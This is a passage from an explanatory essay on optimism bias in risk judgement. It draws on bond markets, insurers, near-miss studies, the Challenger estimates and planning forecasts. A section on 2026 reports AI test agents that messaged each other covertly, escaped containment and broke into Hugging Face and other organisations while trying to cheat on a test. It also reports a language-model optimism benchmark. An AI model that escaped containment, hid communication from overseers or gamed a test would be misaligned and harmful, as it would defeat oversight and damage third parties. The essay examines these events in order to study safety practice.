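Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, δ is 0, g is 2 percent and θ is 1, the rate is 3 percent. Growth of 10 percent a year would raise it to 11 percent. A 5 percent yearly chance of extinction, with growth still at 2 percent, would raise it to 8 percent.

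Long-term real rates were far below such levels when Chow and his colleagues wrote. They concluded that markets were not pricing in either outcome within about thirty years, and that anyone who expected one in that time should consider borrowing more or betting that rates would rise.

The method can't detect a modest risk. A 10 percent chance of extinction spread evenly over fifty years would add only about 0.2 points to the interest rate. Even a 25 percent chance over twenty years would add about 1.4 points. Government borrowing, central banks and pension funds can easily move rates by that much.

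Markets can also be wrong. A trader who bets on higher rates because she expects extinction benefits only if other traders come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money. The few people who hold strong views about AI may not have enough money to move a bond market worth trillions. Some people might save more if they expected AI to take their jobs, which would push rates down.

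The greatest weakness of using interest rates to judge optimism is that rates rise whether investors expect AI to cause a boom or a disaster. Low rates suggest that investors don't expect AI to change much soon. High rates alone wouldn't show whether investors were too hopeful about safety, because they could mean that investors expect to get rich or that they expect to die.

### The investment boom of 2026

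Companies are investing as if AI will be profitable. According to *AI Risks* (2026), by the economics writer Duncan Weldon for the Clark Center Forum, the largest cloud-computing companies were on course to invest about $800 billion in 2026. Weldon cites Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI investment in the United States will rise from 1.8 percent of national income in 2026 to 2.8 percent in 2028. Investment in earlier technologies of similar importance peaked at between 2 and 5 percent, so this would be within the historical range.

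Weldon describes how investors' worries have changed. For a long time they feared that AI wouldn't work well enough to repay the investment. Early in 2026 they feared that it worked too well, and shares in software companies fell because AI might replace their products. By September they were worried about overvalued shares, how much of the economy depended on a few companies, and circular financing, such as a chip maker investing in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips.

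These worries are all about money. Railways and the internet changed the world and still ruined many of their investors, so investors could be right about what AI will do and wrong about what shares in AI companies are worth. A collapse in share prices would suggest too much optimism about profits, but it wouldn't show that anyone had underrated the risk of catastrophe.

High share prices for AI companies don't show that investors think extinction is unlikely. Shares and savings accounts would be equally worthless after human extinction, so someone choosing between them has reason to consider only the futures in which she survives. If AI shares look like the better investment in those futures, she should buy them whether she puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 30 percent.

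### Insurers

Insurers have the opposite incentive to founders, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for the industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

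Those insurers can pay for one very large loss, but they fear a fault in a widely used AI model that would harm thousands of customers at once. Insurance works by spreading independent losses over many policies, and it fails when the losses all happen together. Insurers commonly exclude war and nuclear accidents for similar reasons, without thinking either is likely, so excluding AI doesn't mean they expect a catastrophe. Some insurers do cover AI. Munich Re, for instance, has sold insurance against AI failures since 2018.

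Insurance prices could help researchers test whether AI companies are too optimistic about their own safety, which studies of founders have hardly examined. Extinction can't be insured against, because nobody would be left to pay or collect, but insurers could price smaller disasters, such as an AI system shutting down a hospital network. If an insurer charged $2 million a year for $100 million of cover, it would presumably think the yearly chance of a full claim was below 2 percent. A much lower estimate from the company would be a sign of optimism.

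## Whether warnings and outside checks correct the bias

If AI developers are too optimistic, a serious warning might correct them, but the evidence from studies of other dangers is mixed. People who feel threatened take in bad news better than people who feel safe, but in one study students' optimism had returned three months after an earthquake. Many warnings are also near misses, events that avoided disaster only by luck, and people can easily find them reassuring.

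### When luck looks like success

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, although only luck had kept the near miss from being a failure.

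In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had participants choose between a safer and a riskier option. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about past near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Its members felt safer, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If staff at an AI lab react the same way, a survey of their probability estimates might not show that they feel safer.

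Near misses should often have the opposite effect. Suppose a lab thinks its containment system is equally likely to be good or bad. A good system lets an agent out in 1 run in 100 and a bad one in 1 run in 5, and with either system one escape in ten does serious harm. If an agent gets out and does no harm, the lab should now be about 95 percent sure that its system is bad, because a harmless escape is 20 times as likely with a bad system. But a manager who records only that the run ended harmlessly will lower her estimate of the chance that the system is bad from 50 to 49.5 percent, because 99.9 percent of runs end harmlessly with a good system and 98 percent with a bad one.

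How people interpret a near miss affects whether they take precautions afterward. An article on PreventionWeb gives the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. Its owner could conclude that mudslides are a serious threat or that they don't reach her house. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that did not occur. The pattern held for hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

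*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) provides the most direct link with optimism. People who read about a harmless near miss with a hurricane took fewer precautions than people who read about no near miss, or about one with obvious bad effects. They also felt more optimistic in general, which statistically accounted for their weaker precautions. Their willingness to take risks had not changed. But people can feel more hopeful without making a mistaken forecast, and something else could have caused both the optimism and the weaker precautions.

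These experiments used imaginary situations, as did those in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011). A real near miss gave a similar but weaker result. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed Florida residents as Hurricane Dorian approached in 2019, and surveyed 255 of them again some months after it had missed (*Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, 2024). Their average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, but their estimates of the chance of a flood had not changed significantly. This fits the idea that near misses affect feelings more than stated odds. However, the first survey took place during an emergency, so people may have been returning to their usual level of worry.

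Organisations can also fail to notice near misses. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), the business professor Peter Madsen examined two decades of problems on NASA's unmanned flights and found that staff were more likely to report near misses when the agency put safety above other goals. A project with few reported near misses may therefore be safe, or it may have a weak safety climate in which staff don't report problems.

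### The Challenger estimates

In January 1986 a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

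A safety officer had already taken the outside view, counting 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early flights of new designs might reduce that to 1 in 50, and careful inspection might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people and that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

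Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would make a mission fail.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines best, yet their estimate of the risk of failure was about 33 times lower than that of Marshall's engineers. Technical knowledge evidently didn't make everyone cautious, and some of Rocketdyne's engineers may have been hopeful because they worked for the manufacturer.

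Later flights suggest that the cautious engineers were closer to the truth about the shuttle as a whole. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39 percent if the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

The managers knew before the accident that hot gas had eaten into the seals on earlier flights, although the seals were not designed to erode. In one case the damage was a third as deep as a cut that had made a seal fail in an experiment, and officials said this left "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a new bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

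NASA's standards slipped in other ways too. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but some people at NASA argued that only a completely broken blade should count, which would mean that no engine had ever failed.

Shuttles had flown 24 times before the accident without losing a crew. If the true risk were 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 79 percent, so the record was very weak evidence for the managers' figure. Feynman compared the record to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

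It is less certain that the managers believed what they said. Feynman wrote that officials had "fooled themselves" about the seals, which implies that they believed their own claims. But he left open whether the figure of 1 in 100,000 was for "internal or external consumption", and the agency had a reason to sound confident because it needed money from Congress.

### What the AI labs assumed in 2026

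AI companies test whether their agents can break into computer systems, partly to decide what safeguards the public versions need. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran such tests on isolated virtual computers, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Most agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity shut down part of the company's research system. OpenAI's security team repaired the system and closed the openings it knew about, and testing resumed. By 8 July, when OpenAI says the repair was complete, agents were online again. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, three days after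 Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI's technical report showed that the company had failed to act on several warnings.

This looks like the near-miss experiments, because the company fixed a fault that had done little damage and carried on. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July repair didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. If so, the most important warning never reached them, so they couldn't have discounted it. Optimism might explain why nobody passed it on, but so might ordinary bad communication in a large company.

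Anthropic made a similar discovery, disclosing on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April. Both companies had relied on barriers that failed.

The table lists their main responses. The information comes from the companies' own statements, except for the shelved release, which Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

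| Month in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models for two weeks and holds back its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic reports that it halted external security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI pauses other work that lets its most capable models use tools, after another agent gets past its internet restrictions |
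| September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests |
| November | Anthropic puts off training its next model by at least six weeks |

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside the labs, for the industry to coordinate its speed, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. AI staff also took up the idea in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

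### Beliefs, incentives or overreaction

If developers had been too optimistic, the incidents should have changed their beliefs. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and said that its agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had directed. But it published no estimate of the danger before or after the incident, so outsiders can't measure how much its beliefs changed.

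OpenAI may still have trusted its safeguards too much when it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the new restrictions. This incident doesn't prove the restart was a mistake, because a company can judge a small risk correctly and still be unlucky.

The pauses count against the simplest version of the competition view, in which no lab slows down unless its rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work without waiting for an agreement, although Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause as recently as February. But a lab can pause for a few weeks to repair its test systems and remain competitive. The incidents also changed the labs' incentives, since another break-in could bring lawsuits, new laws or the loss of customers. A lab might therefore have paused without changing its estimate of catastrophic risk. A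 long pause that continued after public attention had faded, while rivals moved ahead, would be better evidence that beliefs had changed.

Those who think fear is the larger error could point out how little harm the agents did. According to OpenAI, the break-in didn't affect its customers' data or its products, and the agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on a test, and their efforts didn't improve their scores.

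Even so, the pauses don't look excessive. They gave the companies time to repair the barriers that had failed, and the September escape suggests that OpenAI's first pause was, if anything, too short. A delay can also be worthwhile when the danger is small. If a six-week delay costs a company $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 5,000. A break-in at one company is little evidence on the much harder question of whether the whole industry should slow down for years.

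### Forecasting from similar projects

The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner collects similar completed projects, works out how far each went over budget, and raises her own estimate by enough to have covered the overruns on an acceptable share of them. Under guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for Britain's transport department in 2004, a rail planner adds 40 percent to her estimate if she accepts a 50 percent chance of overspending, and 57 percent if she accepts only a 20 percent chance.

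Edinburgh's tram line was an early application of the outside view. The planners' basic estimate was about £255 million, which the larger addition raised to £400 million. The line eventually cost £776 million for a shorter route than planned, so the adjusted estimate was closer than the basic one but still far too low.

The British Treasury uses a simpler version. Its guidance on optimism bias gives percentages to add to a project's expected cost and duration, based on the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of large public projects. These are the highest recommended additions.

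| Type of project | Added to cost | Added to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 25% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 54% |

Planners start from these figures and lower them as they deal with particular risks. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending, kept the adjustments but gave preference to evidence from departments' own past projects. A planner who knows about the addition can offset it by starting with a lower estimate.

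Both methods need a record of similar cases, so an AI company could use them to predict how late its next data centre will be, but not to correct its estimate of catastrophic risk. Adding the Treasury's 200 percent to a 1 percent estimate would give 3 percent, but no evidence supports that number over any other.

The outside view can still help with estimating the risk of the earlier steps towards a catastrophe. After 2026, a lab can check how often agents have escaped from test systems that their developers thought were secure. Like the count of rocket failures, this would give engineers a starting estimate that they shouldn't easily abandon just because they are confident in a new design. It would not show how often an escape will lead to a catastrophe.

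### Looking for the fault beforehand

Other correctives can be used without a record. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member writes down why. Members can voice doubts more easily because their task is to find faults. A premortem at OpenAI might have led someone to mention what the internal team saw in May.

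In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to judge a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence more than listing the plan's advantages and disadvantages did. But lower confidence isn't always more accurate, since some plans are good. A vivid story of failure can also seem more likely than it is, so a premortem is better for finding overlooked problems than for estimating the odds of catastrophe.

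Regulators can also require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Britain introduced this requirement for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. By contrast, when engineers at the company that made Challenger's boosters argued for a delay the night before the launch, they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe, according to later testimony by one of them.

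A safety case can fail to correct optimism bias when its writers already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown successfully for thirty years. An AI company could make the same mistake by relying on its record of harmless releases, so someone who would be glad to find a fault should review its safety case.

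Evaluators inside the labs could do that work. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently investigated the agents' behaviour after the Hugging Face incident, but the harm had already happened. Evaluators who worked in the building and could read internal reports might have connected the signs from May with the outage in July.

The independence of outside evaluators would matter as much as their access. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues instead assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution. This is stronger evidence than exists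 for most correctives, but pollution is easy to measure again, while two honest evaluators could look at the same AI system and disagree about whether it might one day cause a catastrophe. Evaluators would be most useful for checking specific claims, such as a claim that agents cannot reach the internet. Even then, they would be useful only if the company had to stop when they found a problem.

### Advice from language models

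Developers might also ask an AI system whether a project is safe enough to continue. If the system is too hopeful, it could reinforce their optimism while seeming to offer an outside opinion. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 language models on 60 situations, such as someone taking an exam or starting a project. They asked each model for the percentage chance of success and, separately, for the chance of failure, and calculated

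score = success − (100 − failure).

A model that answers 60 percent for success and 50 percent for failure scores +10, which Cho and Koshiyama count as optimism. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive average scores, from 4.2 to 16.6. The other two, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7.

These scores are weak evidence of optimism. Each score equals success + failure − 100, so a model that answers 50 percent for success and 60 percent for failure also scores +10, although it rates failure as more likely. A model that always answers 90 percent for success and 10 percent for failure scores zero, however often the projects fail. Cho and Koshiyama accept that one OpenAI model got its high score by overrating both success and failure. The test therefore shows that the models' answers are inconsistent, but it can't show that those answers are more optimistic than the facts support.

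When the question stated the base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25 percent, the models repeated it and the bias score fell to zero. This would help with ordinary projects but not with an unprecedented risk, which has no base rate. Warning one model about optimism lowered its average estimate by only 3.6 points. In two models, adding one favourable sentence, such as that a founder had ten years' experience, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points. A developer who describes her own safeguards favourably may therefore get a more optimistic forecast.

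Models may also behave differently when asked what to do. In a small pilot with seven models and ten situations, six models scored as cautious when they made recommendations. Those scores came from the same kind of formula, so a low score could simply mean that a model did not strongly recommend either choice. A better test would be to have models forecast real events, including whether an AI company's safeguards will hold in its next round of tests, and then compare the forecasts with what happened.
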